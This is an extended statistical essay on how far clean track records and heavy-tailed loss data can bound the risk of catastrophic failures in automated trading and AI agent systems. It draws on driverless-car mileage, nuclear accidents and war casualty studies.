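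People who cannot settle on a complete prior can use conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what they are prepared to defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result. This prevents the assessor from getting a favorable result just by choosing a convenient prior, but they still have to defend the statement.

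### What to count as one trial

An optimist may argue that we should count glitches rather than years, because markets produce thousands of glitches and each could go badly wrong. If each of the 1,461 ultrafast extreme events that Henrichs and colleagues counted in 2021 was a trial, the upper limit on the runaway probability is 3/1,461, or about 0.2% per event.

The 0.2% limit is small because it applies to a single event. At 1,461 events a year, it allows about three catastrophes a year, which is the limit the rule of three gives for one year without a catastrophe. Counting trading days doesn't lower the yearly limit either. Twenty years contain about 5,000 trading days, so the limit is 0.06% a day, which is again 0.15 catastrophes a year.

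Whether we count years or glitches matters when activity grows. Without the short squeeze in American Airlines shares, the number of glitches roughly doubled between 2014 and 2021, or grew about 10% a year. If that rate held throughout the past 20 years and continued for another ten, the next decade would contain nearly twice as many glitches as the whole record so far. Applying the flat prior to glitches instead of years would then raise the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years from 33% to 65%. Counts from two years are weak evidence for a trend, and the two samples had only 81 stocks in common.

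Treating glitches as trials separates how often they happen from how often one does serious harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, make this separation for automated systems in general. They calculate expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of the harm. The middle factor depends on how much the system does without people. In an example based on Knight Capital's 2012 loss, they assume that this factor was 0.9 and that a halt within five minutes and human approval of unusual orders would have cut it to 0.15. If oversight matters anything like that much, glitches that someone could have stopped are much less likely to do serious harm than glitches that nobody could have stopped, so a clean run of the first kind reveals little about the second.

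The rule of three also requires independent trials. About a third of the 1,461 events (492) fell on January 28. Henrichs and colleagues found that the events seldom occur alone and that a day with several is often followed by similar days. They suggest that a shortage of standing offers to buy and sell lasts for a while and makes further jumps more likely. Twenty jumps during one such shortage are closer to one independent trial than to twenty.

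Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model that does not assume independence. Its two unknowns are the chance that any one run of a program fails and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. Suppose that 0.2% of runs fail. If the runs are independent, the chance of 1,461 clean ones in a row is 5%. If nine in ten failures are followed immediately by another, the chance is 74%, because the failures are bunched into a few bad spells that 1,461 runs can easily miss. A market that is dangerous only in rare conditions could produce a long clean record in the same way. A record without failures also offers no direct way to measure how strongly failures bunch.

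It is also unclear whether a jump in one company's shares tests the whole system. Johnson and colleagues thought the two were connected, because the ten stocks with the most ultrafast events in their data were all in financial institutions, and the events seemed to rise and fall with the wider instability that led to the 2008 crisis. They compared the events to the tiny cracks that can appear in an aeroplane's fuselage before it breaks. But Henrichs and colleagues, who traced most of the events to gaps in the standing offers, described them as short and isolated.

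On either account, surviving these events is only weak evidence that a far worse one is unlikely. If Henrichs and colleagues are right, most of the events could never have escalated. If Johnson and colleagues are right, the events are symptoms of a shared underlying condition, so many of them together count as one trial. Henrichs and colleagues use finer-grained data but do not exclude other mechanisms, while Johnson and colleagues rely largely on a single financial crisis.

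The table shows how much the limit depends on what counts as a trial. Its last row counts only failures that spread across a market, such as the Flash Crash and the pound's fall in 2016. That row uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials.

| What counts as one trial | Clean trials | 95% limit per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Each ultrafast event in 2021 | 1,461 | 0.2% |
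| The same, with January 28 as a single trial | 970 | 0.3% |
| Each trading day in 2021 | 252 | 1.2% |
| Each week in 2021 | 52 | 5.6% |
| Each market-wide flash crash | about 10 | 26% |

The last row is closest to the event people fear, and its limit is more than a hundred times that of the first.

### Driverless cars

In road safety, the same arithmetic eventually gave useful answers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they were safe. American road crashes were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, developers would need 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported. That figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing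 3 by the death rate. The most experienced developer then had about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove such cars safe before they went on sale.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would have taken it past 275 million in July. But the test requires 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the 95% limit rises from 3/T to about 4.74/T, and the distance needed rises to 435 million miles.

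The comparison also requires similar driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes, but noted that they use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defended the RAND calculation against a critic who found it simplistic. He pointed out that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Developers update their software often, so engineers have had to work out when miles driven before an update still count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites proofs that those miles can count if there is good reason to believe the update was an improvement.

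Waymo could collect hundreds of millions of miles because it runs many cars at once and because one fatal crash does not end the experiment. Butler and Finelli could likewise imagine testing 10,000 copies of a flight computer. But there is only one world economy, so it accumulates one year of exposure per year, and a civilization-wide financial failure would end the experiment. Simulated markets can run much faster. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long software tests feasible, but that doubt remained about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the test would detect a failure.

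### Twenty months of interacting agents

For programs built on language models, the record is far shorter than 20 years. Its start date is partly a matter of choice, but a reasonable one is April 2025, when Google published Agent2Agent, a standard that lets AI agents from different companies exchange messages and hand one another tasks. If no catastrophe occurred in the 20 months from then to December 2026, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 catastrophes a year. The flat prior gives an 86% chance of at least one within the next ten years, but that figure comes almost entirely from the prior. Someone who had expected about one catastrophe a century would lower their estimate for the next decade only from 9.1% to 9.0%.

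Even 20 months overstates the experience relevant to markets, because trading firms, as Breeden said, use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks. Firms could build up a record deliberately. The 2026 paper on driverless-car software describes how a developer can expand a fleet in stages, keeping the risk small at first and using each stage's safe miles to justify the next. This works if later miles are like earlier ones. An agent that summarises company reports for a human trader gains no trading experience, however many reports it reads.

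## Estimating a heavy tail from a few dozen events

Counting clean years or clean glitches uses only whether each glitch became a catastrophe, so a fault that cost $1 million counts the same as one that cost $1 billion. Many records also include the size of each loss. Hydrologists use the heights of past floods to estimate how often a higher one will come, and someone could try the same with glitches by estimating how quickly losses become rarer as they grow, then extending that pattern to a catastrophic loss. The answer depends on how heavy the tail is, which is hard to measure because few events fall in the tail.

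### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. It applies above some minimum size, the cut-off x_min, and gives the chance that a loss exceeds x as

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one loss in 100 exceeds ten times the cut-off, and one in 10,000 exceeds a hundred times. If α is 1, the figures are one in 10 and one in 100.

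When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. With α = 1 and a cut-off of $1 million, for example, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the average loss. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they contribute another $2.3 million, as does every further tenfold band. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. If α is above 1, each band adds less, and the total settles at α × x_min / (α − 1), which is $3 million for α = 1.5 and the same cut-off. A finite list of losses still has an average when α is 1 or less, but that average tends to climb as the list grows, because eventually a loss arrives that outweighs most of the others.

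When α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Insurers rely on the error of an average shrinking with the square root of the number of claims, so that 100 times as much data gives a tenth of the error. With α = 1.5, the same increase cuts the error only by a factor of about 4.6. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) gives the general rule that the average of the pth power of a Pareto loss is finite only if α exceeds p.

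### Thirty losses

The standard way to estimate α is to choose the value that makes the recorded losses most probable. For n losses above the cut-off, the logarithm of their probability density is

n ln α − α Σ ln(x / x_min),

plus terms that do not contain α. This is largest at

α = n / Σ ln(x / x_min),

and the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is about α/√n. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give both formulas, though their exponent is larger by 1 because it describes the density instead of the chance of exceeding x. The figures from their paper below are converted to match the α used here.

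With a cut-off of $10 million and losses of $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $200 million, the natural logarithms of each loss divided by the cut-off are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 3.00. They add up to 5.66, so the estimate of α is 5/5.66, or 0.88, with a standard error of 0.39. The largest loss accounts for more than half of the sum.

A record of thirty losses is more realistic. If it gives an estimate of α = 1, the standard error is 1/√30, or 0.18, and the 95% range is about 0.64 to 1.36. The average loss is finite only if α is greater than 1, so we could not tell from these losses whether it is finite.

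The uncertainty grows when we use α to predict larger losses. Suppose that about one loss in 30 would exceed the largest of the 30 we have. The next 30 events should then produce about one loss bigger than that, whatever α is. The expected number at least 100 times bigger is 100^(−α), which is 0.01 if α is 1. At the ends of the range for α, it is about 0.05 and 0.002, a 27-fold spread. For losses at least 10,000 times bigger, the expected number runs from 0.003 to 0.000004, about a 730-fold spread. Because α is an exponent, an error in it matters more the further we extrapolate. The largest of the 30 may also be unusually large or small, which would add to the error.

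The record contains fewer than thirty events for the failures people fear most. With about ten market-wide flash crashes and an estimate of α = 1, the 95% range would be 0.38 to 1.62, and the expected number of crashes 100 times bigger among the next ten would range from 0.17 to 0.0006, a 300-fold spread.

The thousands of ultrafast extreme events would give a much more precise estimate of α. Of the crashes that Braun and colleagues counted, 1.1% moved a share price by more than 5%. If their sizes follow a Pareto distribution from a cut-off of 0.8% upwards, α is about 2.5, with a tiny standard error. This α describes jumps in the price of one share, so applying it to a market-wide failure assumes that the same process produces both. But Henrichs and colleagues traced most of the jumps to gaps in the standing offers for a single stock.

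### Where the tail begins

Few records follow a Pareto distribution at every size, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off and discard the losses below it. Clauset and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by simulating samples of 2,500 losses whose true cut-off was known. The estimate of α was accurate at that cut-off, and its error grew quickly as they lowered the cut-off and slowly as they raised it. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) reports that a cut-off that is too low usually makes the tail look too heavy. This can hide "dragon-kings", events that are too large even for the Pareto tail and have a separate origin.

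There is no agreed way to choose the cut-off. Belzile and Davison (2026) reviewed more than 40 procedures in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, and they advise keeping at least 20 or so events above the cut-off. Clauset and colleagues pick the cut-off at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data, and found that this works well with about 1,000 or more events in the tail. For 211 electrical blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002, their method gave a cut-off of 230,000 customers, give or take 90,000. That left 59 blackouts, give or take 35, and gave an α of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3.

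Unreported events also distort the estimate of α. In the earlier example, there were 9,000 trivial, 900 moderate and 100 severe failures. If each class begins at ten times the loss of the class below, one failure in ten reaches the next class at each step, so α is 1. News reports covered 90, 180 and 50 of them. Of the 230 recorded failures that were at least moderate, 50 were severe, which gives an estimate of only 0.66. Including the trivial failures lowers it to 0.14, because 230 of the 320 recorded failures were at least moderate. These estimates exaggerate the danger, since a lower α means a heavier tail. But if firms had hidden all but five of the severe failures, only five of the 185 recorded failures that were at least moderate would be severe, and α would be estimated at 1.57, which understates the danger.

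If only small events are missing, an analyst can raise the cut-off to a size above which the record is complete. This removes the bias but leaves fewer events. No cut-off corrects for large losses that firms kept private.

### Pareto or lognormal

All of these estimates assume that the tail is Pareto. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together. Its tail is also heavy, but it thins out faster and faster as losses grow, so its mean and variance are always finite.

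A small sample usually cannot distinguish a Pareto distribution from a lognormal one. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a Pareto distribution, a lognormal one and an exponential one, whose tail is much thinner. When a sample had 100 or fewer values, their test typically did not reject the Pareto distribution, whichever of the three the sample came from. They also tested 24 real data sets, on subjects from city populations to solar flares, and could rule out the lognormal for only one.

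The table shows why this matters. It compares a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a lognormal one chosen so that both have one loss in 30 beyond 30 times the cut-off. (In units of the cut-off, the natural logarithm of the lognormal losses has a mean of −2.19 and a standard deviation of 2.19, and only losses above the cut-off count.)

| Size of loss | Expected number in 30, Pareto | Expected number in 30, lognormal |
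|---|---|---|
| More than 3 times the cut-off | 10 | 12.6 |
| More than 10 times | 3 | 3.8 |
| More than 30 times | 1 | 1 |
| More than 3,000 times | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

Chance alone could easily produce the differences in the first two rows, so we could seldom tell from 30 losses which distribution they came from. Yet the two distributions' estimates for a loss 100 times the largest one differ by a factor of 34. This is in addition to the 27-fold spread, which assumed a Pareto tail. Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a reason other than the data to expect one distribution or the other. The argument in Nautilus that markets behave like earthquakes would, if it were right, be such a reason to expect a Pareto tail for glitches.

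### Looking for a ceiling

Neither distribution has a maximum, so neither can test the claim that losses are bounded. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events, can. Its central theorem covers a wide range of distributions. Above a high enough cut-off u, the chance that a loss exceeds u by more than x is approximately

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail is Pareto-like, with α = 1/ξ. If it is zero, the tail is exponential, so that each extra million dollars reduces the chance by the same proportion. A negative ξ means that losses have a finite maximum, at u − σ/ξ.

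This maximum is very sensitive to ξ. With u at $10 million, σ at $20 million and ξ at −0.1, no loss can exceed $210 million. If ξ is −0.01, the maximum is about $2 billion. If ξ is zero, there is no maximum.

The variance given in *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) implies that the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, or about 0.18 with 30 large events and ξ near zero. To show by the usual test that ξ is negative, which would mean losses have a ceiling, the estimate would have to be below about −0.36. But Belzile and Davison (2020) note in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* that estimates in real applications are rarely below −0.3 and very often close to zero. Distinguishing an estimate of −0.1 from zero would take nearly 400 large events. Thirty losses can therefore seldom establish that a ceiling exists, even when one does.

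A fit can also imply a maximum where none exists. The bell curve has no maximum, but the theorem's approximation improves so slowly for it that fits to bell-curve data give negative values of ξ. In Belzile and Davison's 2020 simulations, estimates from 20 to 50 events tended to be too low even when the model was exactly right. Extrapolating far beyond the data in those simulations also tended to understate the largest events. *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) reports that the error in estimating a 1-in-1,000 loss grows as the sample shrinks and as the tail gets heavier.

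The Pareto formula appeared to do better because it assumes that ξ is positive. With 30 losses and an α of 1, the standard error is 0.18 under that assumption. Without it, the standard error of ξ is 0.37, and the 95% range for α is about 0.6 to 3.5.

Heavy rain in Venezuela shows how badly an extrapolation can go wrong. Over three days in December 1999, about 911 mm fell on the coastal state of Vargas, and the landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. A model fitted to the annual maxima up to 1998 implied that such rain would come once in about 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable figures. The daily series also did not include the 529 mm that a nearby station recorded on one day in 1951. Belzile and Davison reanalysed the daily rainfall up to the month before the disaster. Even with 142 rainy days above their cut-off, their estimate of the wettest day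 in a typical half-century was uncertain, especially upwards. Their best estimate was 148 mm, with a 95% range of 109 to 247 mm.

### A ceiling known in advance

Some losses have a maximum that is obvious without any data, since a war, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used this limit in studying 565 armed conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They scaled the death tolls to a world population of 7.2 billion. On this scale, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed perhaps 38 million people in the third century, count as 1.35 billion deaths.

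Above a cut-off of 145,000 scaled deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.59 with a standard error of 0.13, which makes α about 0.63. A Pareto tail with that index has an infinite mean, which is impossible for deaths in war. Their solution was to stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. If y is the number of deaths, L the smallest toll they count and H the world population, the transformed toll is

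z = L − H ln((H − y) / (H − L)).

For death tolls far below H, z is almost the same as y, but the gap widens as y approaches H. The Second World War's 228 million scaled deaths become 231 million, and the Three Kingdoms wars rise from 1.35 to 1.50 billion. A war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 to 5.0 billion, and one that killed everyone would rise to infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the heavy tail to z, which has no upper limit, and then converted the result back into deaths.

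They call this average the "shadow" mean. Unlike the sample mean, it accounts for enormous wars that the fitted tail implies but that have not yet happened. For conflicts above the cut-off of 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths and the sample mean is 17.7 million, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio is 2.88 with a cut-off of 50,000 and 1.85 with a cut-off of 1 million. When tolls are not scaled to today's population, it ranges from at least 1.6 up to 7.5.

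The estimate of ξ is robust to gaps in the historical record. When Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly deleted a random selection of up to a tenth of the conflicts above the cut-off, ξ stayed above 1 more than 99% of the time. The shadow mean is less reliable because it depends on how the tail behaves near the ceiling, where there are no data.

The physicist Álvaro Corral raised this objection in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), after Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). He pointed out that nothing justifies their particular transformation, and that infinitely many others would also keep deaths below the world population. Using the same α throughout, he tried nine assumptions about the top of the tail and calculated the average death toll of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths under each.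 The results ran from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, and Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave the highest.

Corral found that the reason is the shape of the transformed distribution, which piles up probability just below the ceiling, as if epidemics that killed nearly everyone were more likely than ones that killed somewhat fewer. Taleb and Cirillo had expected that cutting the Pareto tail off at the ceiling would give a higher mean than their smooth method, but in Corral's simulations it gave a lower one, 17.9 million. He prefers a tail that fades out gradually as the size of the system begins to limit the event, but the point where the fading starts cannot be estimated from the data. He concluded that calculating such averages is pointless and that people should use other measures of risk.

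The economist Michael Spagat objected to a different assumption in *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (Sense About Science USA, 2015). He argued that Cirillo and Taleb treat all wars since Roman times as products of one unchanging process, although the weapons range from pikes to nuclear bombs. Cirillo and Taleb dispute the claim, popularised by the psychologist Steven Pinker, that war has declined. They point out that wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, so 60 years without one is not enough to show a change. Spagat accepts that counts of wars cannot soon settle whether war has declined, but thinks people should therefore use other evidence, such as the spread of trade and international organisations.

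Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, added that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data and had taken the failure to reject "no trend" as proof that there is none. He illustrated the second point with a coin that is fair for 500 flips and lands heads 250 times, then becomes biased and lands heads 35 times in the last 50. A test of all 550 flips does not detect the change, because the first 500 outweigh the rest, but a test of the last 50 alone does. With glitches, people worry about a change towards greater danger. If AI agents made the tail heavier in 2025, an estimate of α that pooled their failures with 20 years of earlier ones could miss the change in the same way.

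### Losses that someone cut short

A censored loss is a recorded loss that an intervention cut short, so nobody knows how large it would have been. Glitch records probably contain many. In December 2018, for example, S&P 500 futures rebounded after a circuit breaker stopped a 2.5% fall. The 9.16% fall in the Flash Crash is also a censored loss if the five-second halt ended it, as The Conversation holds. If Cowen is right that bargain hunters end such crashes, the fall may have been about as large as it would have been without the halt.

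Medical statisticians handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They count each one as having survived at least that long. Doing the same for losses changes the estimate of α to

α = d / Σ ln(x / x_min),

where d is the number of losses that ended without intervention and the sum still includes every loss. Suppose that 30 losses give α = 1 by the ordinary formula, and that halts cut short ten of them. The corrected estimate is 20/30, or 0.67. The chance that a loss of a given size goes on to become 100 times larger rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 22. If halts had cut short all 30, d would be zero, and the record would give no evidence of how losses end when nobody intervenes.

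The correction assumes that the halted losses would have gone on growing like any others of their size. Exchanges halt the fastest falls, so the correction understates the tail if those falls had the furthest to go, and overstates it if the halted prices were about to recover.

Cancelled trades also distort the record, by removing losses instead of shortening them. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. In the example of five losses, cancelling the $200 million one raises α from 0.88 to 1.50, which makes the average loss appear finite. Cancellation does help the people who would have lost that money, but a tail fitted to the remaining losses reflects the exchange's power to cancel trades as well as the programs' behaviour.

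A fit to such a record therefore describes the system together with its safeguards. That makes it suitable for forecasting next year's losses on the same exchange under the same rules, but not for a market without halts or an event that overwhelms them. Taleb and Cirillo mention a model in which every loss that would have passed a ceiling stops exactly there, but trading halts don't limit losses that strictly. In March 2020, the 7% rule paused US trading on four days, and on one of them the S&P 500 still closed 12% down.

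Safeguards that cap each loss may also fail to cap the total. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of reinsurers, which insure insurers and almost always cap the claim on each contract. A reinsurer can sign many contracts exposed to the same risk, and one disaster can then trigger them all. A rule that limits the fall in one market has the same weakness if several markets fail for a common reason.

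### What a wide range still excludes

A defender of the record can reply that a 27-fold spread still has limits. Thirty losses that give α = 1 are hard to reconcile with expecting the next 30 to include a loss 100 times bigger than the largest so far. A 50% chance of such a loss would require an α of about 0.08, far below the bottom of the range. The record would also practically rule out an α of 2.

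The same kind of test also rules out some claims of safety. If losses had an exponential tail, the chance of one 100 times bigger than the largest of 30 would be less than 1 in 10^147, small enough to ignore. Clauset and colleagues ruled out an exponential tail for wars between 1816 and 1980 with only 70 wars above the cut-off. They could not rule it out for blackouts, with 59 above the cut-off, although a Pareto tail fitted better. A few dozen events can thus be enough to reject a thin tail, but ten flash crashes probably are not.

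The most optimistic claim the 30 losses can support is that the next 30 have at most about a 1 in 20 chance of including one 100 times bigger. That holds if the tail is Pareto, the record is complete above the cut-off, and the same process continues with the same safeguards. If trading halts had cut short ten of the 30 losses, the figure would not apply to a market without halts.

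## What other accident records showed before their worst event

Some fields have longer records than automated trading, and in several of them one disaster was far larger than any before it. To test whether past losses can indicate the risk of a far larger one, we can cut off such a record just before its worst event and make the forecast that the earlier data supported.

If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, part of the forecast is simple. Call the largest loss so far r. When some later loss exceeds r, the chance that it is more than k times as large is

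(x_min / kr)^α ÷ (x_min / r)^α = k^(−α).

The chance that a new record exceeds the old one by a given factor depends only on the tail index α, because the cut-off cancels. If α is 1, half of all new records are at least twice as large as the old one, and one in ten is at least ten times as large. If α is 2, those proportions fall to one in four and one in 100.

### Nuclear power

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 accidents at nuclear sites between 1946 and 2014 in their preprint *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They counted any accident that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and measured the harm in 2013 dollars, valuing each death at $6 million. The March 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, cost $166 billion, close to 60% of the total for all 174 accidents.

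Wheatley and colleagues analyze the sizes only of losses above $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported. There were 44 before 1980 and 59 afterwards. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led the nuclear industry to adopt control-room simulators and new emergency procedures. Accidents became rarer and the median loss fell by a factor of about 3.5, although Wheatley and colleagues allow that part of this fall may come from fuller reporting of small accidents. But the tail became much heavier. Before 1980 the chance of a loss fell exponentially with its size, while the later losses fit a Pareto distribution with α near 0.55, an even heavier tail than Cirillo and Taleb found for wars. Anyone who tracked only the number of accidents or the typical loss would have seen steady improvement and missed the change in the tail.

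Their figures let us estimate what the record would have shown without Fukushima. An α of 0.55 from 59 losses means that the logarithms in the formula for α add up to 59/0.55, or about 107. Fukushima contributes ln(166,089/20), or 9.0, because the cut-off is $20 million. Without it, α is 58/98, or 0.59. At that value, about one loss in 200 would be at least as large as Fukushima's. Losses above $20 million were then occurring about 1.3 times a year, so the forecast would have been one such accident about every 150 years. The 95% range for α gives intervals from about 40 to 600 years. A careful analyst in early 2011 could have said that a loss five times the previous record was a real possibility, though not that it was imminent. If an accident did break the record, it had a 38% chance of being at least that large.

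An analyst at the end of 1979 would have had a harder time. The preprint's list of the largest losses includes 11 from before 1980, ranging from $1.33 billion to $8.2 billion. With the smallest as the cut-off, the other ten give an α of 1.3, with a standard error of 0.4. An exponential tail with the same average also fits tolerably, since it gives a 23% chance that at least one of ten losses would be as large as the biggest. The two fits give vastly different probabilities for a loss as large as the one that came next, the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, which the preprint values at $32 billion.

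| Record available | Tail fitted | Forecast for the disaster that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest losses to 1979 | Exponential | Chernobyl: once in 35 million years |
| Ten largest losses to 1979 | Pareto, α = 1.3 | Chernobyl: once in 170 years |
| 58 losses since 1980, without Fukushima | Pareto, α = 0.59 | Fukushima: once in 150 years |

Even the identity of the worst accident is uncertain. Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, gives the costs from the finished study, which values Chernobyl at $259 billion, eight times the preprint's figure. By these figures, Chernobyl set the record in 1986 and Fukushima did not break it. Chernobyl cost more than 23 times as much as Three Mile Island, which the study also revalued, from $2.8 billion to $11 billion. A jump that large has an 18% chance if α is 0.55, but less than 2% if it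 is 1.3. In the abstract of the published *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The estimate of α hardly changed, at 0.5 to 0.6, because it depends on the logarithm of each loss.

*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) reports similar values, between 0.40 and 0.78, from a later version of the data with 216 events. The values did not stabilize as the cut-off rose, but all imply an infinite mean.

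### Did anyone forecast Fukushima?

Two earlier analyses of a smaller database both came after the Fukushima accident, so neither shows that anyone predicted it. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, found an α of about 0.7 for 99 events. They describe the events as ending in 2009, but their charts run to 2011 and they discuss Fukushima. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, used 102 events, the last of which is Fukushima. Their estimates of α range from 0.56 for all 61 losses above $20 million to 0.79 for the 19 largest. Removing Fukushima from the 61 losses raises the estimate from 0.56 to 0.59, the same value as in the larger database.

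Hofert and Wüthrich also show how long it takes to learn the size of a disaster. They used a first estimate of $28 billion for Fukushima, a sixth of the later figure. They estimated from their model a 1% chance of nuclear losses above $20 billion in 2012.

The forecasts made before 2011 came from engineers. In probabilistic safety assessment, analysts list the ways a plant could fail, estimate the chance of each step and multiply along each path. A 1998 study of the Swiss plant at Mühleberg put the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion at about 1 in 10 million. For an average plant, Hofert and Wüthrich's fit to past losses gives about 1 in 33,000, which is about 300 times higher. Mühleberg is not an average plant, and specialists defend the method by noting that most such studies cover only faults that begin inside the plant, which leaves out tsunamis. But anyone who took the result as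 the total risk would have badly underestimated it. A reassuring account of how market crashes stop has the same weakness if it covers only the causes its author thought of.

Sornette and colleagues suggest how small an error could produce so large a gap. In their model, an accident passes through a series of safety barriers. After each one it continues with probability β, and the damage added at each stage is Λ times the damage added at the stage before. When Λ is above 1, the losses have a Pareto tail with

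α = |ln β| / ln Λ.

The engineers' curves correspond to β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, which makes α about 2.2, so the mean and variance are finite. The actual losses correspond to β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which makes α about 0.54. Raising β and Λ by about 5% each therefore turns a moderate tail into one with an infinite mean. Three safety assessments might agree closely on β and still disagree about whether the worst case is tolerable.

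### Dragon-kings

All the forecasts above assume that large accidents are small ones that kept growing. That assumption fails for dragon-kings, which are extreme events with a separate origin. Sornette (2009) developed the idea in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, using "king" for the events' size and "dragon" for their unusual origin. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-Kings*, attribute them to amplifying mechanisms that are not fully active in most events.

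Wheatley and Sornette give the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example. Troop movements carried the virus between continents, and wartime governments censored news of it instead of taking precautions. Ordinary peacetime outbreaks had neither condition, so their death tolls would have been little help in estimating how deadly such a pandemic could be.

The best evidence for dragon-kings in the nuclear record comes from radiation releases. Each step of one on the logarithmic scale used to measure them means ten times as much radiation. Most of the accidents with a known release score about 5 or less, and their releases follow a Pareto distribution. Four score between 7.3 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, a 1957 explosion of stored waste in the Soviet Union. No accidents fall in the roughly hundredfold gap between the two groups. Wheatley and colleagues found that a distribution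 with a separate cluster at the top fitted the releases better than a single distribution (p = 0.04). Each of the four had at least a 94% chance of belonging to the cluster, and the fifth-largest release had almost none.

This result is based on 15 releases, and one of the four, Three Mile Island, is debatable. The scale places it just below Chernobyl, but Sornette and colleagues left it out of their own count of large releases because little radioactive gas and iodine escaped. When Wheatley and Sornette repeated the comparison with 20 releases, the p-value was 0.06.

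The evidence from costs is weaker. Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan stand out from the other losses, but the test for whether they are outliers gave p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11, above the usual 0.05 limit. The largest losses still lie close to a straight line on the Pareto plot, so Wheatley and colleagues kept the Pareto model for most of their calculations. Their summary a year later, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), makes a stronger claim, describing Chernobyl and Fukushima as dragon-kings that together account for 84% of all damage. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) reports the same pattern in a much larger database of accident precursors, the faults that could have led to an accident.

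Tests of this kind can also find dragon-kings that are not there. They check whether the largest events are too big for the distribution fitted to the rest, so they are unreliable if that distribution is wrong. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 from a distribution with no outliers and a somewhat heavier tail than the exponential. Half the time, a good test could not distinguish it from an exponential. In those samples, the outlier tests raised false alarms 30% to 50% of the time, instead of the intended 10%.

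They also applied their tests to price falls within the trading day in stock-index futures from 2005 to 2011, measuring each fall against the previous day's volatility. The largest outlier for all three American contracts was the Flash Crash. For most European contracts, the largest outliers came on the day of the London bombings in July 2005. They class the bombings as an outside shock and the Flash Crash as a product of the market's own dynamics, in which trades set off more trades without any news. They admit that choosing between no outliers and seven for the S&P 500 contract is partly subjective.

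If runaway glitches are dragon-kings, the sizes of ordinary glitches provide no information about how large a runaway would be. Thousands of small price jumps could provide enough information to measure exactly how often a share moves 5% in a second, and still provide none about a cascade that starts only when several large banks stop paying one another. The number of glitches would still be somewhat useful through the rule of three, but only if the mechanism that causes runaways could have started in each of them.

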